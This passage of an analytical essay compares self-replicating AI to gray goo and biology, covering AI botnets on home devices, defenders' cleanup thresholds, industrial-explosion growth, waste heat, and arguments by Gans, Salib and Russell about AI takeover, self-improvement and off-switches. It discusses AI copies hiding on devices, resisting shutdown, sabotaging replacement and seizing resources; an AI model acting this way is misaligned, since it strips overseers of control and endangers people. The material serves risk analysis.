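Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, makes the most detailed version of this argument in Begeek's *Des IA autonomes pourraient bientôt créer leurs propres botnets* (2026). He draws a comparison with Mirai, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices. In 2016 its operators used home routers and internet cameras to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. They also attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which made Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many users.

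Zhou and Freeman think an AI replicator would have an advantage over older malware because it could figure out unfamiliar devices. Bailey answers that the Mirai malware already ran on many kinds of device. A person had to adapt it to each new kind, sometimes just by recompiling it, and AI would automate that work. He therefore expects AI to change the economics of attacks more than their nature.

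This makes the threat more familiar, but not necessarily smaller. If attackers ignored thousands of obscure devices because hacking them took skilled labor, removing the need for that labor adds all those devices to the replicator's feedstock. Experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's study likewise worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about AI getting out of control. But *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that experts doubt a botnet of AI agents could take over the internet.

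Bailey also says that an AI would have to retrain its own model to match the worms that change their form as they spread. That seems too strict, because an agent can rewrite its harness without changing the weights, as the agent in Continual Harness does. Selection could then act on differences between the copies' harnesses, even if their weights were identical.

### How fast must defenders work?

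Suppose a replicator starts with one copy, doubles every three days when nobody interferes, and can reach a million suitable devices. If growth stays exponential, it fills them in about 20 doublings, or 60 days. After 30 days it has only about 1,000 copies, and half of the million appear in the last three days.

Now suppose that owners and security staff find and delete copies at random, so that each lasts L days on average. The population's growth rate per day is

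r = 0.693/T − 1/L

where T is the doubling time without deletions and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The two terms cancel when L is 1.44 times T. With a three-day doubling time, the population therefore shrinks if copies last less than about 4.3 days on average.

| Average life of a copy | What the population does | Time from one copy to a million |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | Doubles every 3 days | 60 days |
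| 30 days | Doubles every 3.5 days | 70 days |
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | 105 days |
| 5 days | Doubles every 22 days | 445 days |
| 4 days | Halves every 37 days | Never |
| 3 days | Halves every 6.8 days | Never |

Slow cleaning barely delays the spread. If copies last a month before they are removed, the replicator reaches a million devices only ten days later than it would with no cleaning. Small improvements in cleaning speed make a much larger difference near the threshold, where copies are removed almost as fast as they are made.

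Luck matters too while there are few copies, since somebody may delete the first one before it has copied itself. If copying and deletion both happen randomly at steady rates, a line that starts from one copy dies out 43% of the time when copies last ten days on average, and 87% of the time when they last five. An attacker can avoid most of that risk by releasing a few hundred copies at once.

The same rule shows why people couldn't stop Slammer. Its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so people would have had to clean each machine within about 12 seconds on average. For Code Red, the limit was 53 minutes. If every copy in Palisade's test had gone on to make another every 50 minutes, the limit would have been 72 minutes. A limit of four days would give a person enough time to notice a problem and fix it.

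Companies watch their servers, but hardly anybody checks what a cheap TV box is doing, so a copy that ran slowly and quietly on one might survive unnoticed for months. Zhou and Freeman also point out that there would be no central point to shut off. Begeek reports that Anthropic suggests internet providers warn customers with infected devices and restrict those devices to a short list of safe sites, as some did against Mirai. This restriction stops a copy from spreading, though the copy may remain on the device.

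Deleting a copy also leaves the device open to reinfection unless somebody fixes the weakness. With a million vulnerable devices and copies that last ten days on average, logistic growth levels off at about 570,000 copies, and the replicator keeps reinfecting devices that people clean. Fixing a device permanently removes it from the pool of vulnerable devices. British law now prevents some of these weaknesses by banning easily guessed default passwords on connected devices.

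Safeguards inside the models would probably help less. According to Begeek, the AI testing company EquiStamp, working with the research group FAR.AI, found that nearly all the readily available methods for removing such safeguards from open-weight models work.

A replicator that spread each copy over many devices would be easier to stop. If owners unplug or reset each TV box once every 60 days on average, a model running across 15 of them would lose one about every four days. That is below the 4.3-day threshold, even with no defenders looking for it. To survive, the model would have to keep spare boxes and move its parts among them, which would slow its copying.

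### Hardware that others made

Like gray goo, an AI replicator of this kind would make copies that make further copies, and it would depend on a finite resource, in this case computers that can run it. Unlike goo, which turns its feedstock into more machines, the software would spread across computers that people had built, and it could not make more of them once it had reached every suitable one.

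AI software that copies itself resembles a bacteriophage, which brings instructions into a bacterium and uses the cell's machinery to carry them out. But this comparison overstates how easily the software can spread, because bacteria breed and replace the cells that phages kill. New TV boxes come from factories, and their makers can fix the weakness that let the software in.

The software also leaves the machines it runs on intact. The owner of a TV box can delete the copy and keep the box, whereas goo would destroy the living matter it digested. The copies could still do severe harm, as the Mirai attack did to the sites it cut off, but most of it would come from what they did with the machines.

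Copying by itself doesn't add computing power. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, a million TV boxes in groups of 15 would produce about 26,000 tokens a second, which a modest rack of data-center chips could probably match. Spreading to household devices would make an AI hard to remove but wouldn't make it very powerful. To keep growing exponentially after filling the existing hardware, the AI would have to get more built, and its growth would then depend on how fast factories could supply it.

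## How fast machines that build machines could grow

Suppose AI-controlled robots ran the factories that build computers, along with the mines, smelters and power stations that supply them. Industry as a whole would then be a replicator, turning ore and energy into more industry. Its growth rate would depend partly on how much of itself it could make.

### The missing part

Closure is the share of what a self-copying system needs that it can produce itself. Gray goo would have complete closure because it would make every part of a copy from the material it consumed, while a robot factory that buys its chips has incomplete closure.

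Suppose robots can make 95% of a new robot, and an outside supplier provides the other 5%. A supplier that could provide everything for 1,000 robots a year could provide that 5% for at most 20,000. If the robots could make 99% of each new robot, the limit would rise to 100,000 a year, and it would disappear only if they could make all of it. If the supplier's output grows by 10% a year, robot production will eventually grow by 10% a year too, however quickly the robots work.

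In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined the parts needed to build a humanoid robot. Factories make seven billion cameras a year but only about three million planetary reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs six reducers, so if all of them went into humanoids, the world could build 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach this limit in about two and a half years. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, but present supplies of torque sensors and roller screws would also run short at between one and two million robots a year.

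Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks incomplete closure would matter little. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. He expects that AI could probably do the remaining tasks by then. The argument assumes that people who lose other jobs can do the ones that are left, which is plausible for packing boxes but much less so for repairing chip-making equipment.

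One commenter on Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), thought that advanced chip plants might hold everything else back, because they are so complex and take so long to equip. Binder replied that chip-making is a small share of the capital an automated economy would need, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip-making capacity.

But a cheap part can still be hard to replace. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and economic statistics that lump all chip-making together can't show that dependence. Binder conceded that a broad category might hide a bottleneck. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be easier to mass-produce, though they need more electricity for the same work.

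### A simple growth loop

For a system with complete closure, the growth rate is roughly

g = s × p/c − w

where p is the value of what a machine makes in a year, c is the cost of building one, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and w is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. The doubling time is 0.69/g.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, reports that US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says "bn" by mistake), so p/c is about a half. The table starts from that ratio and assumes that 5% of machines wear out each year.

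| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 18 months |
| The same, with machines half as expensive to build | 9 months |
| Half of output reinvested | 3.5 years |
| A fifth reinvested | 14 years |
| A tenth reinvested | No growth |
| All reinvested, with a year's wait before a new machine starts work | 2.2 years |
| The same wait, with machines half as expensive | 1.3 years |

Halving the share of output that the system reinvests more than doubles the time it takes to double in size, because it has to replace worn-out machines before it can add any. According to Binder, people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing what wears out. They have little reason to build more factories because there would be nobody to staff them, but robots would remove that obstacle.

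Delays matter most to a system that would otherwise grow fast. A one-year delay lengthens the doubling time by about 40% in the first row and about 75% in the second.

### An economy that copies itself

John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine in the reservoir, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. Binder applied von Neumann's method to US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, steel mills need ore and electricity, and power stations need steel.

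Binder found that the economy could double every 1.1 years if labor were free and factories ran as they do now. Building robots and computers to replace the workers raises this to 1.2 years. Running factories around the clock speeds growth up, while poorer ores, the switch away from fossil fuels, and construction delays slow it down. After these adjustments, he estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years if nobody consumes anything, or 1.2 to 2.2 years with consumption. A later part of the series adds cheaper, short-lived equipment and older production methods, which cut the doubling time without consumption to four to eight months.

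These figures are for an economy designed to copy itself, in which machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today. Getting there takes time, and Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his table it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

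His main assumption is that AI can do all the work. He acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen. This describes the disagreement fairly, but his tables can't show which side is right.

Power stations would be the slowest part of an all-electric version to copy. With today's solar panels, the power industry would take 1.6 years to generate enough electricity to replace itself and everything that goes into it. Binder therefore sketched a panel designed for fast copying. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick that robots roll out on the ground and that lasts a year. Such a system could double in about 16 days, including batteries, 1,000 kilometers of power lines, and the factories that make it all.

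That applies only to the energy supply. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips might take longer to copy, but he doesn't estimate how much longer. Even the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium at around 100 trillion watts, about five times what humanity now uses, unless engineers extracted iodine from seawater and found a design without cesium.

### Fruit flies and chip plants

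Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. Then robots would replace the workers, and the number of robots would initially double about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on the US manufacturing figures, adjusted for round-the-clock operation and better management. In the last stage, very small machines would do the building, and doubling could take days or weeks.

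Growth speeds up between the stages because robots get cheaper as factories gain experience. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take three years, then the next three take 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. These periods add up to six years, at which point the formula predicts infinitely fast growth. That is impossible, so something else must limit the speed, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum.

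The paper rejects bacteria as too simple to build complex machines and instead uses fruit flies, which have brains. A fly takes about seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. The paper's more cautious example is rats, whose population doubles in about six weeks.

But a fruit fly has poor closure. It can't make sterols or about ten of the amino acids it needs, so it gets them from yeast, which lives on sugar from fruit that an orchard takes years to bear. The flies double in a day or so only because other organisms have already done the slow work of producing their food, just as a robot can assemble a copy quickly from delivered parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a simple LEGO robot that copies itself much faster than its weight would suggest, and they note that replication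 time depends partly on how much a machine has to make from raw material.

Some algae and cyanobacteria need no ready-made food, and the fastest double every couple of hours, so the need for food alone doesn't defeat the comparison. The harder problem is that they don't make what industry makes. Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, keep a stable shape at large sizes or move energy over long distances. Nothing known both copies itself in days and makes chips. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, and a wafer of advanced chips spends around three months in the factory.

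Davidson and Hadshar suggest that fast-breeding machines could stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines. This is possible in principle, much like von Neumann's machine with the extra device. But the fast doubling time would apply only to the copying, and the machines would still have to build the smelters and chip plants afterward. Davidson and Hadshar also admit that nobody can program a fly, since there is no "fruit-fly-readable code".

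Size is another difficulty. Freitas and Merkle fitted a trend to 126 species and nine real or proposed machines:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A one-milligram fly comes out at about six and a half days. A 100-ton replicator comes out at ten years, although NASA's design for a lunar factory of that weight assumed one. For a million tons of industry the formula gives a century, which China's industry beat easily. So the trend is a poor guide to factories. Biology shows that small, wet, soft things can copy themselves in hours or days, and it leaves open how fast a system of mines and chip plants could do so. Binder's estimate of weeks deserves more weight, because he counted the materials, but it covers only power.

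### AI's share of today's factories

AI computing is already growing faster than Binder's automated economy. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means doubling every seven months. Data centers' electricity use has grown much more slowly. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their consumption had been growing by 12% a year, which means doubling in about six years. The agency expected them to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI computing grew faster partly because newer chips do more work with the same energy and partly because AI was only a fraction of what data centers did.

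This growth comes from companies buying chips, not from machines copying themselves. Much of it comes from factories switching from other customers to AI customers. A seven-month doubling time shows how quickly money and production can shift to AI, and that pace can't last once there is little left to shift.

Memory chips are getting close to that point. The market research firm IDC says AI orders and long-term supply agreements now absorb about half of all capacity for the two main kinds (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). If AI companies took the other half too, their supply would only double, and they would then need new plants or ways to use less memory. Samsung has warned that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*).

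Memory has become the limiting resource for phones as well. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, when it expects the average price to rise by 16.5% to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*). The main processors were not scarce, but phone makers are buying fewer of them because each phone also needs memory. Shipments of these processors are down nearly 20% this year (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*).

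AI companies got the memory by outbidding phone buyers. Kulveit and colleagues feared that the same would happen with land and energy, but so far the bidding has mostly made phones and computers more expensive. High prices also restrain the AI companies, which have to pay them.

### Trials, permits and buyers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and they want researchers to ask how to speed up trials. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

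Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work. He doubts that regulation could prevent the explosion, because a state or country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

Factory construction offers some evidence for both sides. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The technology is much the same, so most of the difference must come from rules, suppliers and organization, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But the fast builders can increase their output while others wait. Even with the urgency of the Second World War and massive government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic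 rubber industry.

Clinical trials are also a special case, because a drug has to work safely in people. A robot factory that supplies other robot factories has far fewer people to satisfy, so the bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe would weaken as closure increased, although the factories would still need land, permits and power lines.

Machines that build machines would also need buyers for their output, as long as people owned the machines and wanted to be paid. One commenter on Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so the first three or four doublings would have buyers. Another commenter answered that countries in an arms race could absorb any amount of production after that.

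### When industry overheats the planet

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square meter. Six doublings of energy use would make it 64 times larger, or about 2.5 watts per square meter, which is 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Human pollution, mainly greenhouse gases, already has a warming effect of about that size and has raised the temperature by roughly 1.4°C so far. That much waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C.

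Six doublings of energy use would take about 200 years at 2% annual growth, but only six years if energy use doubled every year, as it might in Binder's automated economy. Just over eight more doublings would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, according to Freitas's heat equation.

How soon the planet overheats depends on the energy source. An industry that ran on coal would overheat it much sooner through carbon dioxide. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than other sources, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. With Binder's thin panels, six doublings would cover about a fifth of the world's land, leaving room for only two more.

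Pueyo (2018) points out in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that fusion reactors and solar power stations in space would avoid the shortage of land but not the heat. He adds that accelerating growth could soon use up any slack a superintelligence gained from better technology. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) likewise expect physical limits to become the final bottleneck if computing keeps growing exponentially.

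Heat also limits how close industry could come to the speed of insects. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size, six doublings in size shorten the doubling time only from a year to three months. A robot industry that began with a millionth of today's energy use would go through about 26 doublings instead of six before it reached the same level of heat, and by then it would double in about a day. Davidson and Hadshar's fastest figures therefore require an industry that starts very small and keeps getting cheaper at the same rate through all of those doublings.

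In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI indifferent to people could build factories and power stations until the Earth was too hot to live on. The arithmetic supports the physical part of their argument, since ordinary machines could do this without nanotechnology if they had complete closure and an energy source such as fusion. The AI's industry could keep growing long after the planet had become uninhabitable, because chips can work at 80°C, while a few hours of humid heat at 35°C can kill a healthy person.

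Whether it would get that far depends on whether people could stop it during the years when it was small. It could do serious damage without being indifferent, though. The people who run today's power stations have kept burning coal even though they live on the planet they are warming.

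## What changes when the consumer can plan

People who burn coal can foresee the warming it causes and decide to stop, which neither bacteria nor gray goo could do. A planner chooses its actions by predicting their results, and an AI that could plan well would differ from goo and from living species in several ways.

| | Gray goo | A living species | A goal-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives growth | Instructions to copy | Selection for leaving more descendants | Resources help it reach its goal |
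| Is copying needed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it can use | Whatever its design can digest | What its ancestors evolved to use | Whatever it can learn to use, buy or have built |
| Does it foresee limits? | No | No, apart from humans | Yes, if it plans well |
| How it meets resistance | It keeps copying | Resistant variants survive and spread | It can prepare, hide, bargain or fight |
| What makes it stop | Shortage, heat or destruction | Shortage, disease or predators | Any of these, or its own decision |

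Goo would copy itself whether or not more copies were useful. An AI built to make paperclips would use steel only as a means to that goal, and if it learned to make them from plastic, it might stop seeking steel. It could also grow without copying itself, by adding computers to a single system, hiring people or building ordinary factories. Drexler argued in Times Higher Education that manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machinery that doesn't copy itself, and an AI would have the same reason to prefer such machinery.

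Species can evolve to use new materials, but slowly. In an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, 12 populations of *E. coli* lived in flasks containing citrate, which the species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations, or 15 years. A planner could also prepare for an attack before it came, whereas a species adapts to resistance only after losses.

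The last column describes a capable planner, and not every AI is one. The models that emptied the lake of fish in GovSim did not predict even the next month's catch.

### Planning works in both directions

Phytoplankton in the equatorial Pacific could not fetch the iron they lacked, but oceanographers could bring it by ship. An AI short of a material could likewise find a new source or redesign its machines to need less. It could also avoid notice by operating where its heat would seem normal, such as in a data center, whereas heat would reveal a swarm of goo in a forest.

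Planning doesn't remove every limit, though, because getting around a limit uses resources. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans describes an AI that spends resources on research to make paperclips from more kinds of material. Suppose that spending x units gives it access to 20√x units in total. If it spends 100, it gains access to 200 and has 100 left for paperclips. If it spends 400, it gains access to 400 and has nothing left. It does best to stop at 100, even though its goal sets no limit on the number of paperclips.

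A planner can also make deals. Suppose an AI and its opponents both want a power station worth 100 to either side. The AI would win a fight 70% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. The AI can expect 50 from a fight, and its opponents can expect 10. Both do better if they agree that the AI gets 60% of the station's output and its opponents get 40%. But if the AI were certain to win and would lose only 1 by fighting, it would refuse any share below 99%. Deals also require each side to believe the other will keep its word.

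Foresight can lead a planner to save a resource or to use it up. A patient fishery owner leaves enough fish to breed. But if the fish multiply by only 5% a year and money invested elsewhere earns 10%, the owner may make more by selling them all and investing the proceeds. The mathematician Colin Clark made this point in 1973 about slow-breeding animals such as whales. An AI that understood a forest perfectly might still cut it down if it valued the forest only as building material.

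### Does goo need a mind?

Some writers on AI risk argue that gray goo would require AI. To consume the whole world, a replicator would have to find energy, identify and refine materials, and build working parts in deserts, oceans and cities, while people tried to destroy it. Fixed instructions could not cover every situation, so it would need intelligence. On this view, the danger comes from the intelligence, and whatever makes AI safe would also make replicators safe.

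This is plausible for a replicator that has to overcome everything. But pathogens, which can't plan, do great harm without consuming the world. The chytrid fungus, which causes a fatal skin disease in amphibians, has caused more than 70 extinctions, according to McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, another review, gives 90 extinctions among at least 500 species in decline. The trade in amphibians carried the fungus from the Korean peninsula around the world, so it did not need its own way to cross oceans.

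Diseases often fade before they wipe out their hosts. Suppose each sick frog infects four others at normal frog density, and that this number falls in proportion to the density. Once fewer than a quarter of the frogs remain, each sick frog infects fewer than one other on average, and the disease dies out. The chytrid fungus persists below this threshold because tadpoles and more tolerant species carry it without dying. They keep releasing spores into the water even when a vulnerable species is almost gone.

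Unlike frogs, people can organize a defense, but simple replicators still kill them in large numbers. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million more deaths than expected during the COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 to 2023. That is about one person in 360, and it includes deaths from disrupted health care. These people died despite vaccines and lockdowns, though the toll would surely have been higher without them.

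Extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reports that no pathogen with only one host species is known to have driven that species extinct. So the argument that goo needs intelligence is stronger for human extinction than for catastrophes in general.

Even for extinction, the argument has two gaps. A replicator doesn't have to outwit people if it spreads before they can react, as the Slammer worm did. The intelligence can also belong to the designer. A programmer may work out how to get past a defense, but the virus only repeats the result. Shvydun and colleagues, like Phoenix, think that gray goo would have to be made deliberately.

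Mirror bacteria are the hardest case for the argument. They would be no more intelligent than ordinary bacteria, yet Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined scientists' 2024 warning about mirror bacteria and supported its key findings.

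Research on giving AI the right goals would do little about such an organism, because a bacterium has no goals to correct. Kalra and colleagues recommend preventing its creation, mainly through cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

Gans used an economic model to ask whether a paperclip-making AI would seize the world's resources. In his model, people and AIs differ in strength, and a stronger one can take everything a weaker one owns. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more, it takes all the resources.

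But the AI starts with no strength and has to acquire it. Gans makes two assumptions about how:

- An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power.

The paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a helper that seeks power. Once the helper became stronger, it would keep all the resources for itself, including the steel. The paperclip AI would foresee this problem, which is the same one people face with AI, and leave the helper off. It would still create research helpers, because they would have no power and it could withhold resources from them.

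The paperclip AI might tell the helper to hand over what it gathers and then shut down. Gans replies that the helper could never be sure its work was finished and, since shutting down is irreversible, would stay on and gather more power in case that power was needed.

Gans concludes that such an AI would get resources only through voluntary trade and that people therefore could not be worse off. The second part doesn't follow. AI companies bought their memory chips through voluntary trade, and people who had no part in those deals now pay more for phones.

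It is also unclear why the AI has anything to lose, since in a world where the strong take from the weak, people would take a powerless AI's steel. Gans suggests that property rights might protect the steel. If so, the AI holds back partly because people respect those rights, and it would have less reason to hold back if people stopped.

The result depends even more on the assumption that the helper is certain to betray the AI. Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips alone, a billion with a loyal helper, and none with a disloyal one. If it values every paperclip equally, it should switch on the helper whenever the chance of loyalty exceeds one in 1,000.

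An AI with a bounded goal would be more careful. Suppose it wants exactly a million paperclips and has a 90% chance of making them alone. Even if a loyal helper guaranteed success, the AI would have to be more than 90% sure of the helper's loyalty before using it. But an AI that expected to be switched off tomorrow, with no paperclips made, would accept almost any odds that the helper was loyal. Gans's argument is therefore weakest for an AI with an unbounded goal, the kind most like goo, and for one that already expects to fail.

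### When an AI can trust its copies

Gans acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can learn to gain power itself and still commit its future self to its original goal. Such an AI would need no separate helper and could take everything. He leaves open whether such a commitment is possible.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. He argues that an AI that retrained itself would also risk ending up with different goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI that valued opening chests would not want its successor to value collecting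 keys instead.

Exact copies avoid this problem because they start with identical goals, but whether they cooperate depends on whether those goals are about the copy itself or about the world. Copies that each want to bend as much metal as possible themselves are rivals for metal, while copies that each want the world to contain more paperclips are allies.

Salib expects rivalry to be more common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This is less clear for language models, because developers run many copies of a model at once and use the combined results to train it. A trained model might not distinguish its own success from another copy's. If copies trust one another, an AI could gain power by multiplying, without creating a specialist that might betray it.

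According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. By his reasoning, the AI holds back in only two of the six possible orders, those where the ability to preserve its goals comes last. He also rates a third order as safe, in which the AI recognizes the danger, then learns to preserve its goals, and then learns to improve itself. But such an AI would have no reason to hold back once it could improve itself.

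Salib thinks goal preservation will probably come last because it is the hardest of the three, so he predicts that AIs, if the choice is theirs, will pause at roughly human-level ability. The pause would give people time, but it would end once an AI could make successors that share its goals, which might not include human welfare.

An AI might also improve itself in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems as capable as people could start by building slightly better successors that they could still trust. The essay proposes this to keep AI safe for people, but an AI could use the same method to preserve its own goals. But if each step had a 99% chance of preserving those goals, the chance of preserving them through 50 steps would be about 61%.

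Gans and Salib both assume that the AI decides whether to create a successor. At present, companies decide, so an AI's reluctance to be replaced would matter only if it could refuse or sabotage the work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) reports that AI companies are starting to pursue systems that design their own successors, and that one company, Recursive, is devoted to the idea. As a small test, he asked a publicly available AI to train a language model from scratch. It did so without further help, though the new model was far weaker than the one that made it.

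### Survival as a goal or as a means

Another reason to think AI won't behave like a living thing is that it doesn't have to keep itself alive. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) argues that an organism's first task is to maintain itself. It takes energy from its surroundings to repair its body and reproduce. Present AI systems pursue tasks that people assign, and they rely on people for electricity and repairs. Hossaini concludes that greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine act in its own interest.

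The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. The article prompted an exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a simple model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, the best plan always includes pressing it, however small the chance of being switched off. This is another example of instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the robot to have a survival instinct.

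Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time. If pressing the button removes that risk but creates a 5% chance that somebody else stops the robot, it succeeds only 95% of the time, so the robot should leave the person alone. A task can still give a robot a motive to stop people from switching it off, as Russell argued, but the risk of retaliation may outweigh that motive.

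LeCun added that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. This makes it different from an organism, which needs to maintain itself as long as it lives. But many useful tasks, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, have no natural end. A robot with that task would have a reason to keep operating, although it should accept replacement by a better coffee robot.

LeCun also thought that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because the company had first given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The episode also supports LeCun, because Facebook corrected the objective. Correction would be harder if the system had both a reason and the ability to resist it.

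Hossaini worries mainly about a machine that feeds and reproduces itself. Like smallpox or zebra mussels, it could do widespread harm without much intelligence. He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and audits of energy use to detect machines that had begun to act for themselves. These measures would help against foraging robots, but they could miss an AI in a data center, which can pursue its task with the electricity it already gets through the ordinary supply.

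### Mistakes the comparison encourages

An AI could gain control of a power station by buying it or persuading its owners, and the station would look the same afterward. People who picture a dangerous AI as gray goo would expect a visible swarm instead. Conitzer distinguishes an AI that breaks into computer systems but otherwise stays within the digital world from one that runs factories and sends out space probes. People who watched only for new machines would overlook the first kind, so they would also need to watch who controls computers, money and the permission to use them.

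AI could be dangerous even if gray goo is impossible, since it could use conventional robots or other tools. If an AI had five independent ways to gain power, each with a 20% chance of success, it would have a 67% chance of succeeding with at least one. If one of the five was nanomachines and they proved impossible, that chance would fall only to 59%. These numbers are invented, and the five ways might all depend on one thing that people could block, such as access to computers. General physical limits such as waste heat would still apply.

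Growth doesn't prove that a system has a goal, either. Bacteria multiply without one, and AI computing has grown quickly because companies keep buying chips. A lack of growth is also inconclusive, because a system that can plan might be waiting for a better opportunity. Researchers could get better evidence by changing the system's circumstances, as in the proposed warehouse test. If they blocked its usual source of computing power, for example, a system with the goal of getting more would look for another.
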